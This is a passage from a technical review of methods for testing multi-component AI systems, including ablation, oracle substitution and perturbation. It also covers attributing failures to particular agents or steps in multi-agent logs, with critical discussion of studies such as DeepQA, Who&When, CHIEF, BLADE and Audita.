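| Ablation with refitting | Removes a component and trains the merger again | How much a system built without it would lose | Training questions with known answers |
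| Oracle substitution | Replaces a component's output with the correct one | How much a repair could gain | A person or answer key that supplies the correct output |
| Perturbation | Changes the input in a way that should have a known effect | Which components are unstable | A rule for how each output should respond |

### Removing a component

For an ablation, the auditor runs the complete system on questions its developers have never looked at and stores every answer. The auditor then removes one component, runs the same questions again and compares the answers. If that component is a scorer, the merger still needs a number in place of its score, so the auditor must also decide how to supply one. Some components can't be removed without a replacement. DeepQA cannot choose an answer without a merger, so Brown and colleagues replaced its merger with a very simple one, which lowered accuracy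 by 4.4 points.

Refitting can reverse the result of an ablation. The invented treatment system from the previous section prefers B to A by 0.35 on the log-odds scale. Suppose it has two identical passage scorers with a weight of 0.75 each, instead of one with a weight of 1.5, so its recommendations are the same as before. If the auditor deletes one copy and leaves the other weights alone, passage evidence counts half as much, B's lead of 0.35 becomes a deficit of 0.175, and the system recommends A. If the auditor refits the weights after the deletion, the remaining copy gets a weight of 1.5 and the recommendations stay the same. Both results are correct, because the current system depends on the copy, for instance if the server that hosts it fails, but the developers could build an equally good system without it.

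A small difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Because both versions answer the same questions, the auditor can compare them question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only the complete system gets right, and c the number that only the reduced system gets right. McNemar's test, which IBM used, ignores all other questions and computes

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the removal made no real difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. On 3,500 questions, a net loss of 18 right answers lowers accuracy by about half a point. If the system loses 42 right answers and gains 24, the figure is 4.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it loses 110 and gains 92, the net loss is the same but the figure is 1.4, so chance could easily explain it. Brown and colleagues report that, in IBM's experience, test sets of a few thousand questions could usually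 distinguish versions that differed by at least 0.5 points.

### DeepQA with parts missing

Gondek and colleagues compared four versions of DeepQA's merger, each with more features than the last. The baseline fitted a single logistic regression. Adding standardised copies of each score raised accuracy by about half a point, calculated by subtracting the other published gains from the total. Better handling of missing scores added 2.4 points. The remaining phases, which include using separate models for different question types, merging equivalent answers and ranking the top five again, added another 1.6. In total, accuracy rose by 4.5 points, and precision when answering 70% of questions rose by 5.9 points.

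All accuracy differences among the four versions were significant at the 0.1% level, except between the baseline and the version with standardised scores. These tests do not cover the gain in precision at 70% answered. McNemar's test does not apply directly to that gain because two versions may be most confident about different questions, so their top 70% do not form matching pairs.

Each gain may also depend on the order in which IBM made the additions: standardisation, then the handling of missing scores, then the other phases. If the engineers had added the other phases first, those phases might have contributed more than 1.6 points and the handling of missing scores less than 2.4, though the total would still have been 4.5. Calculating each addition's Shapley value would require results for all eight combinations of the three additions, and the published comparison covers only four.

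IBM's experiments on individual scorers show that one-at-a-time ablation can badly understate the combined contribution of a group of components. Brown and colleagues found that the full system answered 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues correctly. With all 50 evidence scorers removed, leaving the merger only the features from the search for candidates, it answered 50.0% correctly. The scorers together therefore added 21.1 points, or about 740 correct answers. Yet removing any single scorer always lowered accuracy by less than 1 point and rarely had a statistically significant effect. If the 50 scorers had contributed equally and without overlap, each would have added 0.42 points, less than the half-point that IBM's test sets could detect. Overlap made the individual losses even smaller, since the remaining scorers could supply much of the missing evidence.

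An auditor who ran only those 50 ablations might conclude that the system needed none of its scorers. IBM used several other comparisons to avoid this:

- Removing a whole group. Without the 16 scorers that judge whether a candidate is of the right type, accuracy fell by nearly 5 points. Putting back only the most effective of them recovered 3.
- Adding a scorer to a much simpler system, which had DeepQA's question analysis and search but only one evidence scorer. Many components gained between 2 and 5 points there.
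- Testing a specialised scorer only on questions where it applies. A geography scorer was worth 1.9 points on such questions, and far less on a random sample of all questions.

The same component can thus be worth several points in a simple system and almost nothing in a full one. Ferrucci and colleagues also found that the effect of any one algorithm changed as the team added others that overlapped with it. A statement such as "this scorer contributes 3 points" is therefore incomplete unless it names the other components present, and it can become outdated when those components change, even if the scorer stays the same.

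Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge, in which no single cable is indispensable. This redundancy protects users when one scorer fails, but it also makes the faulty scorer hard to notice. A scorer that has returned nonsense for a month may lower overall accuracy by less than the test can detect and still decide some close cases.

### A medical pipeline in 40 configurations

In a RAG system, the language model takes the place of the merger and has no small set of weights to refit. The auditor switches a search component on or off and gives the same model the resulting passages. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) tested 40 configurations this way in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination.

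The pipeline searches medical textbooks. An optional first step rewrites the patient's story as a query of up to 12 words in textbook language. The search returns up to 150 passages, using either dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning, or a hybrid of dense retrieval and keyword search. An optional reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together, then rescores the passages. The best six go to the language model. The experiment used two small language models, Med42, which has extra medical training, and Gemma3, a general model.

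Averaged over pairs of configurations that differed in only one component, the reranker added 1.35 points of accuracy and query rewriting added 0.91. Replacing dense with hybrid search cost 1.85. But the full list of results allows the first two averages to be split by language model, and the split changes the picture:

| Component | Average gain | Gain with Med42 | Gain with Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
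| Reranker | 1.35 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Query rewriting | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.46 |

The reranker is much more valuable than query rewriting for Gemma3, but query rewriting is more valuable for Med42. A developer who used the averages to choose one component for Med42 would choose the wrong one, at least on these questions. The figure for hybrid search is also less general than it looks, because it comes from four pairs, all with Med42, and a single pair without rewriting or reranking accounts for half of the total loss. In that pair, hybrid search lowered accuracy to 55.3%, about the same as with no retrieval.

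Differences this small also need a significance test, since a gain of 1.35 points is only 17 questions out of 1,273. Sultana and colleagues published a significance test for retrieval as a whole but not for the individual components, so their ranking of components is suggestive at best.

The effect of retrieval as a whole is clearer. Med42 scored 55.5% without it and 60.5% with the best pipeline, and McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.00027 for a difference this large by chance. That probability implies that retrieval corrected roughly 180 answers and spoiled roughly 115, for a net gain of 63. A component that helps overall can still harm many individual cases, which matters more in medicine than in an exam. The net gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the same questions were used both to choose the best configuration and to test it.

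The benefit of retrieval nearly disappeared when the experimenters asked Med42 to write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy was then 59.7% without retrieval and 60.3% with it, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.684). With a plain dense search and no rewriting or reranking, accuracy fell to 57.1%. Retrieval therefore raised accuracy by about five points, barely changed it or lowered it, depending on the model's instructions and the rest of the pipeline. These scores don't measure whether the passages supported the answers, and experts would have to assess the passages to determine that.

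### Replacing an output with the correct one

Ablation measures what a component contributes now, but a component may contribute little because it works badly. A developer deciding what to repair therefore needs a different test, called oracle substitution. Someone supplies the output that the component should have produced, and the auditor inserts it into the run, lets all later components work as usual, and measures how much the final result improves. If the auditor corrects several components, the order matters. A correction early in the pipeline changes the input of later steps, so their correct outputs have to be worked out again.

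IBM made a rougher version of this estimate before it assigned engineers to a problem. Brown and colleagues call it "headroom", meaning how much the whole system would improve if a class of errors disappeared. For example, DeepQA couldn't determine whether "his" or "her" stood for the answer in a clue about the novel *Ivanhoe*. The team dropped this problem after counting such clues and finding that they were extremely rare, although it had looked like a common difficulty with language.

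Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, carried out a full set of substitutions on a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three components, which its developers trained separately:

1. A visual detector examines the photograph and lists words for what it contains, each with a score. It knows 1,000 words.
2. A language model writes the 500 most likely captions from those words without access to the photograph.
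3. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

Paid online workers judged the system's captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Other workers then simulated improved components by correcting each component's output. They added missing words to the detector's list and removed wrong ones. They removed the language model's captions that were ungrammatical or described something implausible, without seeing the photograph. They also chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, and workers judged the new captions.

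Corrections to the reranker were 27% effective, compared with 18% for the detector and 3% for the language model. This surprised the designers, who had expected improvements to the detector to help most. They could not have discovered their mistake by testing only the final captions.

The three figures are not directly comparable, however. The workers who replaced the reranker chose the final caption while looking at the photograph, so they made much the same judgment that the evaluators would later make. Those who replaced the language model could delete bad captions but not write better ones, so the 3% measures the gain from filtering the language model's output. A language model that wrote better captions might have produced a much larger gain. An oracle substitution always measures the effect of one particular repair, so Nushi and colleagues advise developers to design human corrections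 that match improvements they could build.

### A blender on a cake

One photograph in the captioning study shows a cake and no blender, but the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed the word "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The language model then used it in an odd sentence, which it ranked only 108th of 500. The reranker chose that sentence even though it could compare sentences with the photograph.

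Nushi and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to separate the three components' contributions to this error. The detector made the first mistake by introducing the blender, but it gave the blender a low score, and either of the later components could have used that score to prevent the caption. Correcting any one of the three might fix the caption, and each correction tested alone would then appear to deserve full credit.

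If two components in a row are faulty, correcting either one alone may leave the output just as bad, while correcting both improves it greatly. A developer who tried the corrections one at a time would abandon both. The only way to find such a pair is to test combinations of corrections, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional component.

A correction can even make the output worse. Another photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After workers corrected the word list, the system wrote that a person wearing glasses was holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard. There was no person in the photograph, but the language model had learned from ordinary captions to associate glasses with people rather than teddy bears, so it added a person.

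*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) suggests an explanation for this result. The correction removed "computer" from the word list, but it also raised the score of every remaining word to 1.0. "Glasses" had previously scored 0.63, and the higher score probably led the language model to include it. If so, the inflated scores did more harm than the corrected word list. Removing "computer" and leaving the other scores unchanged would test this explanation.

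Later components adapt to the usual mistakes of earlier ones. A language model trained with unreliable word lists learns to ignore some words and add others. When the lists improve, these adjustments cause errors until someone retrains the model. An oracle substitution without retraining can therefore underestimate the eventual benefit of a repair, just as an ablation without refitting can overestimate the loss from removing a component.

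### The best parts in one clinical system

People made the captioning corrections, but in practice a developer usually replaces a component with a model that scores well on that component's task. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested this approach on 2,400 patient cases, using a system that divided diagnosis among agents that gather information, interpret it and name the disease. The researchers tested different language models in each role and then built a "Best of Breed" system from the top performer for each task.

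That system was efficient and gathered information well, with an information accuracy of 85.5%, but its diagnoses were right in only 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a top multi-agent system in the same study. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 9.7-point gap with this many cases, since about 160 per system would be enough to make it significant at the 5% level. Comparing against one of the best of several systems does exaggerate the gap a little, because top scores tend to be partly due to luck, but hardly by ten points.

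The study offers two explanations. The first is that the measures of information gathering assessed whether the agent followed clinical guidelines efficiently, not whether it collected what this particular diagnostic agent needed. The second is that the diagnostic agent performed poorly with reports from unfamiliar models. Further comparisons support a mismatch. Systems with two identical models and one different model did as well as systems with the same model throughout, while systems with greater variety, such as Best of Breed, did markedly worse.

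An oracle substitution could help separate the two explanations. If the diagnostic agent received a complete and correct set of findings in a standard format and its accuracy recovered, the fault would lie in what the other agents passed on. If it still did poorly, the agent itself would be the weak part, whatever its score in the selection test. The distinction matters because introducing a standard report format is much cheaper than replacing the model.

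The result may also depend on how the researchers chose and connected the agents. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that they selected each agent on a single measure, and that the agents passed on their results without discussing them or being able to ask for more information. A diagnostic agent that could request a missing blood test might have narrowed the gap. The study also calls for validation in other clinical settings. Still, it shows that high component scores can coexist with a worse final result, so those scores should not be the only evidence that a system is safe.

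### Disturbing the input

Oracle substitution requires someone to know the correct output, and for many components nobody has recorded it. Perturbation avoids this problem by comparing a component's outputs before and after a change to its input. If a doctor enters the same case with the symptoms in a different order, a diagnostic component should give the same result. If the doctor adds an allergy to penicillin, penicillin should disappear from the recommendations. An auditor can test either expectation without knowing the right diagnosis.

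Software engineers call such an expectation a metamorphic relation. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, apply these relations to every component in a system. Let x be an input, x̃ the disturbed version, and f a component. A metamorphic relation M is a condition on all four quantities,

M(x, x̃, f(x), f(x̃))

which should be true if the component works properly. Their main example is a vision system for an autonomous railway maintenance vehicle. An object detector finds things such as signals and speed signs in a photograph. When it finds certain objects, it calls one of five classifiers to read the details, such as the speed limit on a sign.

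The test adds simulated fog, snow, blur or noise to photographs taken from the front of a train. The detector passes if it finds no new objects in the disturbed photograph and the objects it still finds keep their labels and trigger no additional classifiers. The overlap between each object's old and new bounding boxes must also be more than 90% of the total area the two boxes cover. A classifier passes if its label stays the same.

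From these checks, SETA calculates each component's share of the failures:

1. A component's score Sᵢ is 1 if all of its relations hold in a run, and 0 if any of them fails.
2. The system's score S is the product of the component scores, so it is 0 whenever at least one component fails.
3. The failure score FCᵢ is the share of the runs with S = 0 in which component i failed.
4. The normalised weight is αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ), so that the weights of all m components add up to 1.

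(The published algorithm also adds a count when a component runs on only one of the two photographs, which can happen if fog hides a speed sign from the detector.)

Suppose that 100 disturbed runs fail, and that the detector fails in 80 of them and the speed-sign classifier in 40. The failure scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If no other component failed, the two must have failed together in 20 runs. Suppose also that in all 20, the detector had drawn the box in the wrong place and cut off part of the sign. Only the other 20 of the classifier's 40 failures then originated in the classifier, but its weight remains 1/3. SETA's weights measure how often a component's failures occur together with system failures, not how many failures a repair would prevent. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the attribution as correlational, not causal.

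The association is partly built into the definition of system failure, which here means that a component broke one of its relations, whether or not the final output would have misled the vehicle. A detector box that moves by a tenth of its width counts as a system failure even if the classifier still reads the correct speed limit. To connect the weights with actual harm, an auditor would have to define failure by the final output and correct one component at a time to see which failures disappear.

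Only two of the five classifiers ran in the rail experiment, those for speed signs and main signals. The detector had the highest published score under all ten disturbances listed, ranging from 0.07 for one kind of noise to 0.50 for changes in brightness. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The detector is therefore a sensible place to start looking, but it also faced the strictest test. It had to satisfy several relations for every object in a photograph, while each classifier only had to keep one label unchanged.

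The paper presents the three scores as normalised weights, and its formula would make them add up to 1 in each case, but they add up to 1.05 for brightness and only about 0.10 for one kind of noise. They are probably closer to failure rates, so the order of the components is more informative than their shares.

In a further check on three image classifiers with known accuracy, SETA's estimates, made without an answer key, were within two points of the true figures. They ranked a custom-built network as the weakest, although another network, VGG16, was less accurate by only 0.16 points. The check worked because accurate classifiers also tend to be stable, which isn't guaranteed. Perturbation can find only the errors that its relations describe. For example, a component that ignores kidney function gives the same dose recommendation however the auditor rewords the case, so it passes every rewording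 test. Only a relation that requires the dose to change when kidney function changes would expose the error.

### Component tests and end-to-end tests

Researchers disagree about whether to judge such systems mainly by their parts or by their final output. The strongest case for end-to-end testing rests on the experiments above, in which correcting the word list made a caption worse and the best clinical parts produced a worse diagnostic system. Brown and colleagues reached the same view from engineering practice. They used component tests to check that a new part worked as designed, but with few exceptions they accepted it only if it improved the complete system.

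Kästner and colleagues give a theoretical reason why good test results for separate components do not guarantee that the whole system works. They compare the captioning system with software that calculates income tax. Each part of the tax software has a specification that determines the correct output for every input. If every part meets its specification, the whole calculation is right, and if the result is wrong, a developer can find the part that broke its specification. Learned components have no such specification. Nobody can define the one correct list of words for a photograph, and a component that is right 95% of the time may fail on the inputs that another component sends it.

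Supporters of component testing can accept all of this and still argue that end-to-end tests miss faults that matter. Suppose a component that checks for dangerous drug combinations changes the recommendation for 1 patient in 500. Removing it lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a test on several thousand patients could easily miss. Testing the component on 500 patients who take conflicting drugs would readily reveal its absence. IBM's geography scorer is a milder example. End-to-end tests also give developers little help after a failure because, as Chowdhury and D'Souza point out, these tests can detect that a system has failed but cannot identify the component responsible.

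The two sides disagree less about testing components inside the running system. Tests of an isolated component usually give it clean inputs, so they miss errors caused by another component's mistakes. The captioning experiment avoided this by inserting corrected outputs into the real pipeline and judging the final captions. It measured the component and the system in the same run, but required paying people to correct and judge the outputs.

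Whether end-to-end or component tests should carry more weight depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two complete systems needs their results on patients like its own, and can't infer those from high scores for the parts. A developer repairing one of the systems needs to know which change would improve the diagnoses, which the overall score doesn't show. If the hospital later replaces only the language model, the earlier end-to-end result no longer applies. The component results may not apply either, because the value of every other part was measured with the old model.

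## Finding the faulty step in recorded runs

The experiments in the previous section measure how components behave over many cases. To explain a single failure, an auditor has to read the trace of that run and find the step that caused the wrong answer. This task is called fault attribution, and it is simplest when every step produces a complete answer and the auditor knows the correct one.

### Comparing each stage with the known answer

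Barrak (2025) studied a pipeline of three language models in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing that answer, and a critic gives the final answer after reviewing the executor's answer and keeping or changing it.

Let P, E and C be the three answers and y the correct one. A stage repairs an error if it receives a wrong answer and returns the right one, and it does harm if it receives the right answer and returns a wrong one. Critic harm, for example, means that E = y and C ≠ y. When the final answer is wrong, the algorithm also names the error origin, which is the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. A run can fail in four ways:

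| Planner | Executor | Critic | Flags for the later stages | Error origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic harm | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Executor repair, critic harm | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor harm | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Planner |

Suppose the premises of a question are that every nurse on a ward is vaccinated and that someone on the ward is not, and the system must choose what follows. The planner picks A, "Someone on the ward is not a nurse", which is correct. The executor keeps A because the unvaccinated person can't be a nurse. The critic changes the answer to D, "Nothing follows", on the grounds that the text mentions only nurses. End-to-end evaluation would record only a wrong answer, but the flags record critic harm, so the developer can work on the critic and leave the other two stages alone.

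Barrak ran eight arrangements of three models on 263 standardised exam questions, 127 programming questions and 283 logic questions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model made, repaired or introduced an error.

| Model | Planner error, exams | Planner error, programming | Planner error, logic | Executor repair / harm | Critic repair / harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35 | 0.79 | 15.19 | 1.27 / 0.25 | 2.66 / 0.25 |
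| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.43 | 3.94 | 22.03 | 10.01 / 0.25 | 3.04 / 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 40.49 | 11.02 | 28.62 | 2.28 / 1.33 | 5.20 / 0.89 |

Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. The repair rates are hard to compare because they are shares of all runs, including runs with nothing to repair. The paper also describes them as totals over all experiments, but all twelve repair and harm figures match whole numbers of runs on the exam questions alone. Claude's 10.01% repair rate as executor, for example, is 79 of 789 runs. Claude had far more errors to repair than Gemini did, because in one of its three arrangements as executor it followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its arrangements, Claude repaired about half of the errors it received, Gemini about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve. By this measure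 Claude is still the best executor, but Gemini moves ahead of GPT-4o. The harm rates are based on very few cases. The highest, Claude's as critic, is 10 of 526 runs.

The stage records also help explain the paper's largest gain in accuracy. With Claude in all three roles on the programming questions, the structured pipeline scored 97.64%, 36 points above the 61.42% scored by a simple pipeline in which each model passes on a letter. Barrak credits the structured handoffs, but different instructions or a different answer format probably account for most of the gain. Claude as planner was already right on 96% of those questions before any handoff, while Claude answering alone, outside the pipeline, scored 54%.

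Barrak also concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. This is partly due to the definition of error origin, which counts every question that all three stages get wrong as a planner error, even if the executor and the critic each make a new mistake. The low harm rates suggest that the later stages would usually have preserved a correct plan, although questions that all three stages get wrong are probably harder than average.

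These flags work only if every stage produces an answer in the same form. A search step that returns passages, or an agent that opens a web page, has no answer to compare with the key.

### The decisive error in a long log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark containing the logs of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each a team of agents for a single question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built system of five agents that supplied 58 of the logs. The questions require agents to search the web, read files or write code, and most steps produce no answer that an auditor could mark right or wrong.

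The benchmark asks for the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If the new run is τ⁽ᵗ⁾, the error at step t is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one is the decisive error. This definition assumes that later steps adjust correctly once the error is fixed. Suppose one agent chooses the wrong drug and another then makes an unrelated arithmetic mistake in the dose. Correcting the drug might not have made the real run succeed, because the second agent might well have made the same mistake again. Under the benchmark's definition, the choice of drug is still the decisive error.

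Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the faulty step, gave a reason and noted any doubt. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log. The procedure did not include rerunning the corrected systems.

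Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it identified. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step, or 8.77% for the step on Magentic-One's logs. Naming the agent is easier because there are only a few agents, and each may act many times. However, a developer who knows only that the web-browsing agent failed still has to search through everything it did.

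### Turning a log into a graph

A judge that reads a log from top to bottom easily mistakes the step where an error appears for the step where it began. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a task requires a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, notes the limit at step 14. The web-browsing agent overlooks it at step 16, and the failure appears at step 19. To decide whether the orchestrator or the browsing agent was at fault, an auditor needs to know what each received.

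Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, reconstructs this from the log:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks and lists what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
2. It links subtasks, agents and steps whenever one used or depended on the output of another.
3. For each subtask it writes the conditions that a successful result would have to meet. The paper calls these conditions a "virtual oracle", but unlike the corrected outputs in oracle substitution, they are only the model's estimate of what was required.
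4. It works backwards from the last subtask, looking for results that fail the conditions, and narrows the search to particular agents and steps.
5. It clears steps that only passed on a bad input, and errors that a later step corrected.

CHIEF has a special rule for loops, in which agents repeat the same actions without progress. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps issuing the same command despite error messages, and to the executor if the planner tries new approaches and the executor fails each time.

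On Magentic-One's logs, the graph alone raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%. Adding the backward search and final screening raised accuracy to 29.3% for the step and 77.6% for the agent. In these tests, the judge knew the correct answer to the original question. A language model draws the graph, so an invented link can lead the search to the wrong agent, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. CHIEF also relies on worked solutions to similar questions, which it takes from the same two collections as the benchmark's questions, excluding the question under examination. A hospital that wanted to use the method would probably have to write its own worked solutions.

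### Checking how each agent used its information

A link between two steps shows that information may have passed from one to the other, but not which of them made the mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. All the steps were linked, but the error began when the next agent misread this result as Honolulu and Quincy. The later agents repeated the mistake.

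BLADE therefore examines handoffs, meaning pairs of steps in which one relies on the other. For every step, a decision model called Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE selects at most two likely sources per step and asks Jev how the receiving step used each one. Jev chooses from nine labels:

- Three raise no suspicion: faithful use, no actual use, and too little information to tell.
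- Four mark a possible new error: treating an unverified claim as fact, using information that does not fit the task, misreading the source, and correcting one error while adding another.
- Two concern existing errors: passing one on, and correcting one cleanly.

Jev then rereads the whole log with these findings and selects the decisive step, which may be one that the handoff check did not flag.

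Jev found the decisive step in 14 of Magentic-One's 58 logs without any of this evidence, in 16 with the links, and in 18 with both the links and the handoff findings. On the 126 logs from the generated teams, the counts were 63, 65 and 68. Each finding is a useful hint but weak evidence on its own. In the Who&When logs, a flagged decision was the decisive step 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for an unflagged one.

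### How good the scores are

The table compares published results on Who&When, as percentages of logs. FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for actions that occur mostly in failed runs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another graph method and reports the highest accuracy in finding the faulty step in logs from the generated teams. New methods appear almost monthly, so some may already have exceeded these figures.

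| Method | Correct answer supplied | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once, in Wang and colleagues' test | No | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| FAMAS | Yes | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | Yes | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| CHIEF | No | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
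| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | No | 63.8 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| BLADE | No | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

When they aren't given the correct answer, the best of these methods find the exact faulty step in about 55% of the generated teams' logs and 31% of Magentic-One's. The differences between the leading methods are tiny. BLADE leads on Magentic-One by a single log, and in Guo and colleagues' own comparison, the simple method of repeatedly halving the log found just as many steps when it used the same model.

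Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from the underlying models. In Wang and colleagues' test, reading the whole log at once found the faulty step in 15.9% of the generated teams' logs, which is worse than guessing. When Guo and colleagues gave the same task to Jev, it found the step in 50.0%. BLADE's extra evidence added four percentage points to that. Guo and colleagues rebuilt all the competing methods on Jev, which makes the comparison of strategies fairer, but they did not test those methods in their original form.

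The percentages also depend on where the labelled errors occur. If most of a benchmark's labels fall on early steps, a method that always guesses an early step will score well without analysing the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only the gain over a method that guesses from position alone. Exact matching can also undervalue a method, since a near miss may still save a developer hours of reading. In one comparison in *DeFA* (2026), a judge that read the logs step by step found the exact step in 27.2% of them and came within three steps in 60.9%.

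A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't need expert labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. Attribution is much easier on these runs than on natural failures. BLADE found the exact step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, compared with 31.0% of natural failures from the same system. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly perfect.

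Run length may explain part of the difference, since BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1% on inserted errors in runs with more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors can also leave traces of their own. Guo and colleagues found that Magentic-One's progress notes still contained the original instructions, and that in 636 of 811 runs the only step that disagreed with its note was the one with the inserted error. A method that scored well by noticing this mismatch would be useless on a real failure, so they removed the notes before testing.

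### Duties and replay

An agent can also contribute to a failure by doing nothing, as when a checker lets a wrong answer through. Du and Chen address this in Audita by registering duties before the system runs. A duty is a rule that an auditor can check against a component's own inputs and outputs. One duty in their experiments requires a solver's final answer to match its working. Another requires the aggregator, which combines the solvers' answers, to follow a declared rule.

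After a failure, Audita checks whether each agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether this affected the result. It assesses the effect using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, and it reports a cause only after rerunning the system without that cause and confirming that the failure becomes less likely. If an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, Audita reports both facts.

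Du and Chen tested the method by injecting faults into a pipeline that solves school mathematics problems. The pipeline, which consists of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, ran on three sets of 480 cases. The responsibility error is the total difference between the responsibilities a method reports and those in a reference verdict, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Responsibility error |
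|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with the correct answer to each problem | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answer (the deployable variant) | 0.159 |

Audita did slightly better when it wasn't given the correct answer because of honest errors, where a solver follows all its duties and still gets the problem wrong. The variant given the answer counts these errors as breaches, contrary to the reference verdict.

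Du and Chen wrote that reference verdict using the same idea of duties as their method, so the table largely measures how closely each method follows a duty-based standard. Without duties, Audita does no better than the simple method of changing one message at a time. Its lead over Shapley values is also modest, at 0.064, with standard deviations across the three sets of 0.042 for Shapley values and 0.030 for Audita. With the smallest of the three models they tested, Shapley values did better, at 0.041 against 0.111 for Audita.

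When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it. For a developer who wants to improve the system, the most important error to fix may be one made without breaking any rule.

Audita also needs a system it can rerun. On the Who&When logs, which are only text, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, below the 41.3% to 51.1% scored by three simple judges using the same model. It named the right step in 32.1% of cases, within the range of the judges' step scores. Du and Chen do not claim an advantage there.

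### More than one cause

All the scores on Who&When are based on a single faulty step per run. Zhang and colleagues recognize that a run may contain several decisive errors, and they choose the earliest so that each log has one label. This works for a benchmark but can mislead a developer. In the example of the wrong drug and the wrong dose, fixing only the first error would still give the patient the wrong dose of the right drug.

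In Du and Chen's mathematics pipeline, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility for 138 of the 145 failures with a single injected fault. This was by a duty-based standard, under which the aggregator was responsible because performing its duty would have stopped the solver's error. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose name suggests a supervising role stayed silent during the decisive error and was not labeled as responsible. However, a name is weak evidence of a duty, and these systems had no registered duties.

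Wang and colleagues still assign each failure a single cause and say that their method is untested on failures that build up from many small deviations. *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores ten aspects of a run separately, including planning, tool choice and faithfulness to the tools' output, then reports a primary cause and any secondary ones. This gives a developer a fuller picture, but the scores come partly from a language-model judge, which in the paper's experiments was also one of the models under test.

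The labels are also uncertain because experts can agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about which mistake was the most serious. Zhang and colleagues use a discussion procedure to produce one label per log, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. A method that contradicts a label may be wrong or may have found an equally defensible answer, and its score drops in either case.

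### What a rerun can establish

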